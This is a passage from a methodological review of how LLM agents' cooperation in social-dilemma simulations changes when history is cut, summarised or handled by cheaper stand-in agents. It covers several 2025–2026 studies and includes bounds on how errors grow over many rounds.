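In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout groups that mixed short and long history windows cooperated more than groups with only one window length. Three agents with 2-round windows contributed 82.6 percent of the time, and three with 80-round windows contributed 45.8 percent. Groups with one long-window agent reached 88.7 percent, and groups with two reached 90.1. The result for three long-window agents varied by 24 points between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. The GPT-OSS-20B results were less surprising. Contributions fell from 47.4 percent with three short-window agents to 28.2 with two and 15.9 with one. Because mixed groups can behave as Llama-4-Scout's did, a researcher can't estimate the error of a partly shortened simulation by averaging the results from fully shortened and unshortened groups.

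### Memory when agents can choose their company

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), agents could leave their partners, unlike those in the games described so far. The 100 agents moved around a two-dimensional space for 500 steps and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby. All of them used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had a set of personality scores. They remembered between zero and three past interactions with each opponent, even after that opponent had moved away.

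Over ten runs per condition, cooperation fell from 89.9 percent with no memory to 26.0 percent with one remembered interaction, 13.9 percent with two and 7.8 percent with three. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. Agents without memory gathered in stable cooperative clusters. With one remembered interaction, the clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and with three, the agents scattered and defected. In a simulation like this, a shorter history changes who meets whom as well as how agents treat each other, so comparing only cooperation rates would miss part of the effect.

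"No memory" means different things in this study and the window experiment. The agents that Hishiki and colleagues gave no memory could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so they knew about as much as an agent with a one-round window. Their result therefore need not contradict the window experiment, where moving from no history to one round raised cooperation in 24 of 28 combinations. In both studies, adding history beyond what a one-round window provides usually lowered cooperation.

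The simulation's setup probably contributed to the drop in cooperation. The software made about half of the agents defectors at the start and later reversed 3 percent of all choices at random, so agents with memory always had betrayals to remember. Without the personality scores, cooperation fell much less, from 96.2 percent with no memory to 50.9 percent with memory of three interactions, over three runs each. A check of a history shortcut therefore has to use the same character descriptions as the main study.

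An earlier version of the paper also reported experiments with another model, Gemma 3:4b. The revised version omits them until the team has validated them further, so for now the study only provides evidence about Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Asking what an agent would do

One-step comparisons show how memory affects single decisions. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described past outcomes of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model for its next move. They asked 50 times for each possible outcome of the last round, then ran a version that described the last two rounds.

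After a round of mutual cooperation, four of the models always cooperated, whatever had happened in the round before it. Claude Sonnet 4 defected if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round. When shown only the last round, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so cutting its history to one round would make it more forgiving.

For GPT-5, including a second round of history in the prompt could have the opposite effect and make it more willing to cooperate. When the prompt described only the last round, GPT-5's strategy lay between two standard rules that both defect after being exploited. With the longer record, GPT-5 was willing to cooperate after being exploited if the record showed that it had exploited the other player the round before.

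These differences might never appear in a simulation. Pal and colleagues also let the five models play each other with complete histories and told them the game would last at least ten rounds. All 15 pairings cooperated in every round. Because no model exploited another, Claude Sonnet 4 never faced the situation in which the second round changes its choice. A free-running comparison of one-round and two-round windows in these games would find perfect agreement, even though the decision rules differ.

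### Erasing history during a game

Another way to test the effect of history is to remove some of it partway through a game. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a programmed opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, they deleted either the records of the opponent's defections, everything but the last three rounds, or everything but the last seven. In a control arm, they left the record unchanged.

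Cooperation fell in every arm. The researchers concluded that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse, but the results from their control arm, where nothing was erased, don't support this. Cooperation fell by 5.4 points in the control arm, 5.1 after defections were deleted, 4.4 with three rounds and 7.0 with seven. These averages include agents that never saw any history. Among agents that did, cooperation fell by 10.0 points in the control arm and by 4.2, 7.0 and 9.2 in the others, so it fell less with every form of erasure than with none.

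Much of the fall comes from the first round. Agents that could see history all cooperated in that round, before they knew anything about the opponent, and almost stopped cooperating in the second. This raises their average for the period before the cut by about 6 points.

The design also made window length unlikely to matter. The opponent defected in every round, so its behavior in the last three rounds was the same as in the last 14. Three runs for each combination of model and settings were also too few to detect small effects. The experiment does show how information can survive a cut. In half of the runs, the agents wrote reflections that stayed in later prompts, and the erasure did not remove them. A reflection might still favor defection after the record it was based on is gone. Monoli and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to these notes, since cooperation fell by 8.3 points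 with reflections and by 2.7 without. But the control arm had nearly the same gap, so the notes may have encouraged defection regardless of the erasure. Anyone who shortens the game record in a simulation such as GovSim still has to decide what to do with the agents' own notes.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

The closest thing to a comparison of summaries with full runs is a study of conversations. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had pairs of agents play the same two characters through 40 episodes. Each episode gave the characters a new situation and private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a particular film. Agents in one arm received complete transcripts of all earlier episodes, while those in the other received a summary of 200 to 300 words for each one, written by a language model. The summaries covered what had happened, which negotiating methods had worked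 and what the agent had learned about the other character.

GPT-4 scored each episode for how believable the characters were and how far they achieved their goals. With complete transcripts, both scores declined over the 40 episodes for all three models tested. Agents confused themselves with the other character or pursued goals from earlier episodes. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept nearly perfect scores, and Llama 3.1 declined less than it did with complete transcripts.

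The summary is a success if the aim is to build a better agent, but it failed to reproduce the behaviour of agents that read everything, because it removed the decline that a full run would have shown. A researcher who used summaries to test whether relationships between agents deteriorate over time would have reached the wrong answer for two of the three models. The scores are also not cooperation rates, because an agent can achieve its goal by compromising or by getting its own way.

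The ordinary episodes rarely required agents to remember anything, so Goel and Zhu wrote five harder ones that did. In one, a character wants help with a trivia question from a friend it helped in an earlier episode. Agents with summaries achieved their goals much less often in these harder episodes, while people did as well as before. GPT-4o scored 6.9 out of 10 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory. The summaries therefore preserved some useful information, but no agents had complete transcripts in the harder episodes, so we can't tell how much the summaries lost.

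With GPT-4o, 300-word summaries produced better scores than 50-word or 1,000-word summaries, and the 1,000-word summaries produced the worst. Removing any one of the summary's three parts also lowered performance in the harder episodes. A longer summary therefore doesn't necessarily match a full run more closely. An equivalent test for cooperation would vary whether the summary includes broken promises, past punishments and the agent's own defections, and compare each version with full runs.

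### Costs that task success does not show

Agents may behave differently even if the main outcome stays the same. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of the window study, tested this with single agents that had to complete ten connected tasks within 24 turns. Some tasks had hidden conditions, such as having to come after another task, which the agent discovered only by trying. The agent could look up the state of the project or carry out a task, and the software counted the two kinds of action separately.

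One shortcut cut the history to a fifth of its length by dropping the oldest turns. Another used the same amount of text but replaced the dropped turns with a list of the facts the agent had observed. Ordinary software wrote this list, so it could not contain invented facts. Each row of the table averages ten runs on the harder version of the tasks.

| Model and history | Tasks completed | Look-ups per run |
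|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, complete history | 80% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.5, oldest turns dropped | 85% | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, complete history | 83% | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, oldest turns dropped | 72% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, dropped turns replaced by facts | 83% | 19.5 |

GPT-5.5 showed no significant change in the share of tasks it completed, though the 95 percent interval ranged from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 21. But it made three times as many look-ups to recover lost information, which a researcher who recorded only completed tasks would have missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed a significantly smaller share of tasks only when the history was reduced to a tenth of its original size.

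The list of facts prevented nearly all the extra look-ups, even though it took up no more space than the recent turns alone. When Liu replaced some of the facts with invented ones about tasks and resources that did not exist, look-ups rose by 57 percent, but the completion rate again did not change significantly. Dropping old turns caused no surge in ALFWorld, another test environment, where agents could observe the relevant state again.

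Cooperation games contain both kinds of information. In GovSim, an agent can get the number of remaining fish from the software, but that number doesn't show who broke last month's agreement. If agents can look up the past or ask each other about it, a shortcut may leave cooperation unchanged but lead them to ask many more questions, so the shortcut saves less. If they can't recover the information, losing it is more likely to affect their choices. Researchers can look for these extra questions by comparing queries, messages and tokens per decision in full and shortcut runs.

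### Whether the shortcut makes agents look too cooperative

If we treat the 80-round window of Liu and colleagues as the nearest substitute for a full run, a 2-round window overstates cooperation by at least 3 points in 18 of the 28 combinations and is within about 1 point in the other ten. Removing all history gives less cooperation than the 80-round window in 23 of the 28. Shortening the window slightly can therefore switch a simulation from overstating cooperation to understating it.

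Cutting history can also change which model appears more cooperative. In the Trust Game with a 2-round window, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 92.7 percent of decisions and Mistral-7B in 37.8 percent. With an 80-round window, the figures were 7.3 and 34.8 percent. All seven models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

Whether cutting history raises or lowers cooperation also depends on what the missing rounds contain. In most of the games where cooperation declined, a long record was full of defections, and hiding them helped agents cooperate again. Hiding a record of cooperation can lower cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 50.8 percent of Trust Game decisions when it saw only the last two rounds, but in 97.4 percent when it also saw 78 earlier rounds of invented cooperation. If a real group had cooperated for a long time and then had a brief conflict, a short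 window would show only the conflict, so the agents would probably cooperate less than in a full run.

A summary can raise or lower cooperation, depending on which events it includes. One that describes an uneven past as generally friendly could raise cooperation above the level of both a short window and a full run, as the invented records did. Before choosing a shortcut, the researcher can read the early rounds of a few full runs and compare the share of defections in the part that would be removed with the share in the part that would remain. If the two differ greatly, the shortcut will give agents a distorted picture of their past, and the comparison with full runs should include histories of that kind.

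## Do cheaper stand-in agents reproduce the full simulation?

Stand-in agents can come close to the overall result of a full simulation even when many individual decisions differ. Most of the evidence concerns opinions, markets and segregation rather than cooperation, but it is still useful for cooperation research because it shows which kinds of interaction stand-ins can preserve. Agents that respond to a particular partner's past moves are among the hardest to replace.

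### Copying decisions from similar agents

Zheng and colleagues tested their method, Adaptive Prototype Simulation, on an eight-stage story about a chemical attack on a subway. At each stage, agents learn something new, such as the contents of a leaked safety report, and choose one of five attitudes to the government's response, from full support to complete distrust. Each agent has a profile drawn from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The agent's prompt also summarizes the previous choices of ten neighbours.

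The software first sorts the agents into clusters with similar profiles. In every round, it queries some agents from each cluster, called prototypes. It infers each remaining agent's decision from the five prototypes in its cluster with the most similar profiles, giving closer prototypes more weight. Suppose two prototypes at distance 1 choose support, and three at distance 2 choose doubt. Their weights are 1, 1, ½, ½ and ½, so support receives 57 percent of the weight and doubt 43 percent. The software records the agent's decision as support, and the agent's neighbours see that choice in the next round. But when the software adds up the group's opinions, it counts the agent as 57 percent support and 43 percent doubt.

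Agents with very unusual profiles have no similar prototypes, so the software queries the most unusual ones directly in every round. It also moves queries towards clusters where copying has worked badly.

The full simulations used for comparison had the same profiles, network and story, but kept their own record of past decisions. If the full agents had received the copied decisions as their history, the comparison would have missed any errors that built up through the prompts.

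### How close the results were

Zheng and colleagues compared the final shares of the five attitudes using Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be the share of full agents that chose option i, qᵢ the share in the shortcut run, and mᵢ the average of the two. The divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

It is 0 if the shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the two runs have no options in common. The table also shows how often an agent's recorded decision matched the same agent's decision in the full run.

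| Agents | Method | Queries | Divergence | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Learned stand-in | 8,000 | 0.166 | 49.0% |
| 10,000 | Grouped representatives | 20,700 | 0.150 | 34.4% |
| 10,000 | Prototypes | 20,800 | 0.014 | 66.2% |
| 1 million | Prototypes | 83,400 | 0.062 | 51.7% |
| 10 million | Learned stand-in | 8 million | 0.264 | 41.1% |
| 10 million | Grouped representatives | 329,700 | 0.191 | 32.5% |
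| 10 million | Prototypes | 209,900 | 0.094 | 54.4% |

The learned stand-in is a small neural network trained on the language model's answers. The prototype method clusters agents by profile, past opinion and neighbours' opinions, queries one agent per cluster and copies its answer to the others. It did much better than the learned stand-in. At 10 million agents, it cut queries 381-fold but running time only about ninefold, from 9.56 days to 26.64 hours, because clustering and copying also take time.

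A divergence of 0.014 may still be too large for a cooperation study. If agents could only cooperate or defect, a divergence of 0.014 with base-2 logarithms could mean 43 percent cooperation in one run and 57 percent in the other. That 14-point gap would fail a 5- or 10-point margin. A divergence of 0.094 could mean about 32 and 68 percent. Zheng and colleagues do not state their formula, however. With natural logarithms, 0.014 would correspond to a gap of about 17 points. If 0.014 is the square root of the divergence, which some software reports instead, the gap would be about 2 points. A study of cooperation should therefore report the difference in cooperation rates directly.

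The divergence is also calculated from a corrected estimate of the group's opinions, not from the decisions that agents passed on to their neighbours. The correction comes from shadow audits, which are extra queries whose answers do not affect the run. In a separate test with 12,300 queries, the divergence was 0.019 with the correction and 0.075 without it. A researcher could use such a correction to estimate a cooperation rate, but it would not fix the moves that other agents had already responded to.

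The fall in accuracy from 10,000 to 10 million agents may not be due to group size, because the number of queries, as a share of a full run's, also fell from 26 percent to 0.26 percent. The two largest simulations also used a different language model. Zheng and colleagues compared against only one full run at each size, and their confidence intervals leave out run-to-run variation, so it is unclear how closely a second full run would have matched the first. Ten more full runs at 10,000 agents would have cost about $61, at $6.12 each.

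### Checking every round

Zheng and colleagues also compared all eight rounds of a 10,000-agent simulation with a full run. The divergence rose and fell, peaking at 0.094 before ending at 0.015. Checking only the last round would have missed the peak, which was more than six times as large. Errors did not simply accumulate, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one short run. Every stage of the story gave all the agents the same new information, which may have made the two simulations more similar again. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such outside events, so two runs that differ early may remain different.

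The method also worked in three other stories with six rounds each, where the divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.027. In one of these, agents had to decide whether to evacuate before a flood, and one of their options was to prepare only if their neighbours did. This story is the closest of the four to a collective action problem, but it wasn't a social dilemma because agents gained nothing by letting others evacuate first. Its final divergence was 0.025, and 85.0 percent of decisions matched.

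### Why the most accurate stand-in may not be the best

The comparison at 10,000 agents is partly unfair to learned stand-ins because the neural network received only an agent's profile and the round number, so it could not respond to neighbours or to the agent's own earlier opinion. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave every method 15,500 queries. One method was another learned stand-in, retrained each round, which also received the agent's previous opinion.

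| Method, 15,500 queries each | Divergence | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone in a cluster its most common answer | 0.167 | 32.1% |
| Draw answers at random in the cluster's proportions | 0.016 | 53.9% |
| Copy from agents at the centres of small clusters | 0.029 | 60.5% |
| Learned stand-in, retrained each round | 0.017 | 58.9% |
| Prototypes | 0.011 | 62.4% |

With the same number of queries, the learned stand-in was nearly as close to the full run as the prototypes were, and random draws did about as well. Random draws avoid the error of using the most common answer, which would turn a cluster where 60 percent of agents cooperate into one where everyone does. They also had lower divergence than copying from central agents, even though they matched fewer individual decisions.

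*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He et al., 2025) reports the same conflict between individual and group accuracy. Its system, Light Society, simulates how opinions spread from influencers to their followers. A small neural network uses both agents' profiles and opinions to predict whether the follower will agree, disagree or stay neutral. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 answers per topic from the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

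The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with missed cases and false alarms, measured the network's accuracy on individual decisions. The group-level comparison was between how often followers changed their opinion under the network and under the language model. On whether people will build a city on Mars within 50 years, the network's best F1 score during training was 0.843, but its rate of opinion change was then 7.14 percentage points away from the language model's. Three training rounds later, the F1 score had fallen to 0.835, but the gap had shrunk to 2.48 points.

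A classifier can make this error by always choosing the most likely answer, as the rule that always cooperates did in the earlier example of exact matching. In a cooperation game, this could remove the occasional defection that starts a conflict or the act of forgiveness that ends one. Guan and colleagues recommend first selecting several stand-ins with high individual accuracy, then choosing the one with the closest group result. The researcher needs to choose it using one set of full runs and test it on another, because the best of several candidates may have matched the first set partly by luck.

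Guan and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents while replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the language model's decisions. They described the resulting opinion curves as qualitatively consistent, with almost the same turning points. This is a good way to test whether errors increase as stand-ins make more of the decisions, but they judged the curves by shape rather than against an equivalence margin. The design also limited the effect of a wrong decision, because influence ran only from influencers to followers, so a follower with the wrong opinion could not pass it on.

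Close agreement between stand-in runs does not show that the stand-in reproduces the full simulation. In five Light Society runs with a billion agents and no language model, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by at most 0.006 percent of its average, but a stand-in with the wrong decision rule would give equally repeatable results. Light Society also simulated trust games, which are closer to cooperation, but language models played both roles, so those games did not test the stand-in.

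Comparisons with real-world data can be misleading too. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked GPT-3.5 how each type of person would behave, then drew individual decisions from the estimated probabilities. In one test, they used 400 queries to generate a weekly work decision for the whole population. This method forecast unemployment with a mean squared error of 24.6, compared with 57.0 for individually queried agents.

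But the individually queried simulation had only 300 agents, which the researchers scaled up to represent the city. They were testing which method best predicted the real world on a fixed budget. The stand-ins could predict it better than the 300 agents did without behaving like 8.4 million separately queried agents, so their lower error is not evidence that they reproduce the full simulation.

### When an average agent is enough

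Itkin tries to predict, before anyone runs the simulation, whether a stand-in will work. The method replaces every agent with one average agent, described by a formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model. Itkin argues that the method's accuracy depends mainly on what the agents perceive.

If all agents see one shared signal, such as the inflation rate, their individual variations tend to cancel out. Suppose each agent independently cooperates with probability 0.5 after seeing the signal. The share that cooperates then has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.5 for 10,000. The error from using an average agent as a stand-in therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2).

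Adding members to a community doesn't cancel out the error if each community sees its own version of the signal, because everyone in a community then makes the same kind of mistake. The error shrinks only as communities are added, in proportion to B^(−1/2) for B communities. If agents respond to their neighbours in a network, the error depends on who is connected to whom, and it may stay the same or even grow as the population grows.

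Itkin, for example, reconstructed the party in *Generative Agents*. In the original simulation, news of the party reached 13 of 25 agents. In the reconstruction, it reached 11.4 on average when agents told only their acquaintances, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. The acquaintance-only result matches the original only approximately, because Itkin had to guess the network, and other plausible guesses gave results from about 7 to 19.

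Itkin preregistered several tests, writing down the predictions before seeing the results. All three predictions about how an epidemic spreads through different contact networks held. The next tests used formulas fitted to the answers of a DeepSeek model playing the households in EconAgent. All five predictions about decisions on how much to spend held. The error shrank as N grew when agents shared one signal or made independent mistakes in reading it, but persisted when whole communities made the same mistake.

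For decisions about whether to work, two of the five predictions failed. When agents made independent mistakes, the error stayed at 0.018 for every population size from 100 to 3,200. When Itkin increased the number of communities from 5 to 80, the error fell by a factor of 1.93 instead of the expected 4.

Itkin later traced both failures to the shape of the agents' response. Spending changed almost in a straight line as the signal changed, but willingness to work levelled off. With a curved response, the average reaction to many different signals is not the reaction to the average signal. For example, suppose an agent cooperates with probability q² when it sees a share q of the others cooperate. If half the agents see 20 percent cooperation and half see 80 percent, their average probability of cooperating is

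(0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34.

An average agent that sees 50 percent cooperation cooperates with probability 0.25. The 9-point error remains however many agents there are. In Itkin's case, the calculated error was 0.018, exactly matching the error that had not shrunk. The explanation is convincing, but Itkin found it after seeing the failures.

The main predictions also held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from five companies' models. Independent mistakes averaged out for some models but not for others, depending on how curved their responses were. A researcher would therefore need to refit the response after changing the model.

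These tests have two limitations. Itkin saved each set of predictions in the project's records together with its results, so the records cannot prove that the predictions came first. More importantly, the tests with language-model answers compared the average agent with a population of other fitted formulas, not with a live simulation that queried the model every round. They therefore show when averaging is safe if the formula is right, but not whether the formula would remain right as a live simulation moved into new situations.

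Group size can itself change how agents respond. In an opinion game, Itkin found that GPT-4o became worse at following a narrow majority as the list of other agents' opinions grew longer. Adding a count of each opinion to the prompt removed the decline. A stand-in fitted to groups of 20 may therefore be wrong for groups of 1,000, even if all the agents see the same information.

A traffic game is the closest of Itkin's examples with language-model answers to a shared-resource problem. In the game, 16 commuters choose between two routes that slow down as they fill up. The stand-ins' average travel time was 4.7 percent above the theoretical equilibrium, compared with 1.33 percent in a published simulation using GPT-4o. But Itkin fitted the stand-ins to DeepSeek, so this comparison can't separate the effect of using stand-ins from the effect of changing models.

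### Agents that respond to particular partners

In many cooperation games, each agent responds to its own partner rather than to a signal that everyone shares. According to Itkin's argument, adding agents to such games may not remove the errors of an average stand-in. The stand-in can match the overall cooperation rate and still get the pattern of cooperation wrong.

Stand-in agents can match the full simulation's cooperation rate and still get earnings wrong. For example, a large population might play the Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs, with every agent copying its partner's last move. If half the pairs start with mutual cooperation and half with mutual defection, no pair ever changes. A stand-in version could replace every agent with an average one that cooperates with a probability equal to the population's last cooperation rate. Cooperation stays at about 50 percent in both versions,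 but both partners cooperate in half the pairs in the full simulation and only a quarter in the stand-in version. With the payoffs used earlier (3 points each, 1 each, or 5 and 0), average earnings are 2 points in the full simulation and 2.25 with stand-ins. A larger population would not remove this error.

A stand-in can also get the cooperation rate itself wrong. Suppose agents cooperate only if their partner did so in both of the last two rounds. In the full simulation, the rate still stays at 50 percent. An average agent that treats the two earlier moves as independent multiplies the population's last two cooperation rates, which gives 50, 50, 25, 12.5, 3.1 and 0.4 percent over six rounds. The rate falls because averaging removes the difference between partners who cooperate consistently and those who don't.

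Prototype simulation, as Zheng and colleagues used it, has a similar weakness. An unqueried agent's decision depends on how similar its profile is to those of the prototypes, not on what its neighbours have just done. Two agents with the same profile would therefore receive the same decision even if one had just met a cooperator and the other a defector. In many cooperation experiments, all agents use the same model and instructions, so their profiles are identical and only their histories differ. A prototype method for these games would also have to match agents by history.

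The alternative is to give each stand-in its own partner's past moves, but this can quickly cancel the reduction in queries. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 16 possible two-round histories and 1,024 five-round histories. Asking the model for 50 decisions after each history takes 800 queries for two-round histories and 51,200 for five-round histories. A full run with 100 agents and 500 rounds takes 50,000. A fitted formula can predict decisions after histories that weren't sampled, but the researcher then has to check its predictions on histories not used to fit it.

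How much history the stand-in needs depends on the task. When Itkin measured how DeepSeek changed its attitudes after a series of interactions, earlier interactions combined had 47 percent of the influence of the current one, and nearly all of that came from the most recent few, so a stand-in for that opinion task might need only a short memory. But Liu and colleagues found that, in some social dilemmas, cooperation still changed a great deal when they extended the history window from 20 rounds to 80, a change that a stand-in with a five-round memory would miss.

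### Replacing one rule with a language model

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made the opposite replacement, using a language model for part of a rule-based agent's work. They began with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which red and blue agents live on a grid. An agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise moves to an empty square. They had a language model count the similar neighbours for one agent, while ordinary rules controlled about 320 others.

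They compared the two versions using statistical model checking, in which software repeats a simulation until its estimates reach a chosen precision. Twenty simulations of each version were enough to estimate the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with a 95 percent confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. The two curves looked the same, and t-tests found no difference at any step. The version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the original.

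Choosing the precision in advance is a good way to set the number of runs. But Blando and colleagues did not test for equivalence, and a single agent's happiness changes the overall share of happy agents by only about 0.3 points. The language model was also supposed to reproduce a simple count, so counting correctly would leave the results unchanged. No version let language models control all the agents, so the study doesn't show whether rules can replace a whole population of language-model agents.

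Their preliminary tests of four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on short messages from neighbours are more directly useful. The two larger models always counted correctly, but the smallest made several kinds of mistake, and the next smallest never produced a usable answer when it had three neighbours to classify. A smaller model from the same family can therefore misread the situation before it even chooses a strategy. Anyone who uses one as a stand-in should first check that it reads the situation correctly, with prompts as long and complicated as those in the real simulation.

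### Strategies written once as code

Unlike an average agent, a strategy that a language model has written as a program can track a particular partner. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, such programs played 1,000-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, far longer than most simulations that query a model every round. In later games by Willis and colleagues, players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not reward or punish individuals.

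Both studies compare written strategies with one another, as their research questions required. These comparisons can't show whether a model would make the same choices as those strategies if the software queried it every round.

There are good reasons to expect a program to play differently from the model that wrote it. Willis and colleagues chose code partly because language models that play move by move can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. A program that detects the pattern correctly may play better than the model. It also has no long prompt to read, so it may not reproduce the changes in cooperation that Liu and colleagues found with longer histories. But a program can only follow the instructions it already has, so it can't reconsider its strategy as a model can when something unexpected happens.

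A method from Willis and colleagues could help test whether stand-in agents reproduce the full simulation. They ran each model-written program on all 5,461 histories that can arise before a move in a four-player, seven-round game, and recorded how often it cooperated after each one. To test a shortcut this way, a researcher could ask the original model for 50 decisions after each of 200 of these histories, a total of 10,000 queries, and compare its cooperation rates with those of the programs. The comparison should include many programs, because the same model can write very different strategies from the same instructions. Willis and colleagues collected 512 for each combination of model, game and attitude.

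A compromise is to let the model revise its program during the game. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents write a program that plays ten rounds, then inspect the results and their opponent's code before writing the next one. Seeing the opponent's code changes the game, so a researcher who only wanted to save queries would have to hide it. The researcher could then compare agents that choose each move directly with programs that the model rewrites every 5, 10 or 50 rounds. If cooperation changes as revisions become less frequent, being able to reconsider matters in that game, and a strategy written once is a poor stand-in for the full agent.

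## Why can a shortcut pass a short test and fail later?

A shortcut can match full runs for 50 rounds and still give the wrong result over 500. By round 50, it may not have removed anything from the prompts, its errors may be too small to notice, or the event that decides the outcome may usually come later.

### Shortcuts that are not yet active

Suppose a researcher wants to use an 80-round history window, the longest that Liu and colleagues tried, in a 500-round game. The window removes nothing until round 82, when it drops round 1. In a 50-round test, the shortcut runs and the full runs use the same prompts, so even 1,000 runs of each would provide no evidence about the window's effect.

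A somewhat longer test isn't much better, because the window leaves out more as the game goes on. In round 100, it leaves out 19 of the 99 earlier rounds, and in round 500 it leaves out 419 of 499. To observe 50 rounds in which the window leaves anything out, the researcher needs a 131-round test. With five agents and 400 tokens a round, one full run of that length takes 17.3 million input tokens, nearly seven times as many as a 50-round run. In the last round of that test, the window would still leave out only 38 percent of the history, compared with 84 percent at the end of the main study.

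The oldest rounds also disappear first. If agents agree on a rule in round 1, they lose the record of it in round 82. They can still see 80 rounds in which everyone followed the rule, so the loss may have no effect until someone breaks the rule and the others no longer know that they had agreed to it.

Some software summarizes the history only when the prompt reaches a token limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 400 tokens a round, the first summary comes after round 80. If the software then cuts the prompt to 8,000 tokens, it summarizes again every 60 rounds, and a 500-round run contains seven summaries that affect later decisions. Every summary after the first is partly a summary of a summary, so it can repeat or worsen an earlier mistake. A 100-round test contains only one summary and can't reveal this. The timing also depends on how much the agents write, and a group that writes 640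 tokens a round reaches the limit after 50 rounds. If agents write more when they quarrel, the software will shorten the history of quarrelling groups first.

Researchers can easily detect an inactive shortcut by recording how many tokens it removes from each prompt. A stand-in agent is harder to check because one that forgives every defection behaves exactly like a stricter agent until someone defects.

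### How small errors can grow

A shortcut that is active from the start can make errors too small to notice in a short test. Itkin gives an upper limit on how large these errors can become.

Let z_t be the cooperation rate of the full simulation in round t, and s_t the rate of the shortcut simulation. Let F be the rule that turns one round's rate into the next in the shortcut simulation. The one-step error ε is the most that the shortcut can be wrong after a single round if it starts from the correct rate:

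|z_{t+1} − F(z_t)| ≤ ε.

If two shortcut simulations differ by d points, they differ by at most L·d points one round later, where L is the growth factor. The gap shrinks by at least 10 percent each round if L = 0.9, but can grow by up to 5 percent each round if L = 1.05.

Now let e_t be the total error in round t, which is the difference between z_t and s_t. In the next round, the shortcut adds a new error of at most ε and turns the old error into at most L times its size, so

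e_{t+1} ≤ ε + L·e_t.

Both simulations start from the same point, so e_0 is zero. The error is then at most ε after one round, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After T rounds, the terms add up to

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is 1, the sum is T·ε. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the simulation lasts. The table shows the limits, in percentage points, for a one-step error of 0.5 points.

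| Rounds | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 10 | 16.5 |
| 50 | just under 5 | 25 | over 100 |
| 100 | just under 5 | 50 | over 100 |
| 500 | just under 5 | over 100 | over 100 |

Two cooperation rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so an error limit above 100 points rules nothing out. With a growth factor L of 1.05, the limit passes 100 points by round 50. When L is above 1, Itkin suggests relying on the one-step error for only about 1/ln L rounds, or about 20 rounds when L is 1.05.

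In GovSim's fishery, an error can grow as fast as the formula allows. Suppose the agents in full runs catch a total of 50 tons a month, the most the lake can sustain, and a shortcut raises the total to 51. The first month's catch leaves 49 tons, which double to 98. Later months start with 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, so in the sixth month the agents can no longer catch 51. The stock is lower than in the full runs by 2, 6, 14, 30 and then 62 tons. These shortfalls equal the formula's limits for ε = 2 and L = 2, because the doubling of the fish also doubles any shortfall. In a three-month test, catches would be only 2 percent too high, and the lake would hold 86 tons at the end. A shortcut that lowered the total catch to 49 would not affect the stock, since the lake can't hold more than 100 tons.

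This example assumes that the agents never adjust their catch. If they always took half of whatever was in the lake, a shortfall would neither grow nor shrink. The growth factor therefore depends on both the agents' responses and the rules of the game.

The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual error can be much smaller. If L is 1 and each round adds an error of half a point in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total after 20 rounds is 2.2 points, compared with a limit of 10. When Zheng and colleagues checked prototype simulation over eight rounds, the error rose and fell rather than building up steadily.

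The two quantities are also hard to measure. The researcher can start shortcut runs from cooperation rates 10 points apart and see how far apart they are one round later. But L is the largest factor by which any gap can change in one round, so an average gap of 9 points doesn't establish that L is 0.9. Showing that the one-step error is below half a point would take about 171,000 decisions from each agent if they cooperate about half the time and the researcher doesn't pair the decisions. And if agents remember many rounds, the next cooperation rate depends on more than the current one, so the calculation has to include the history they can see.

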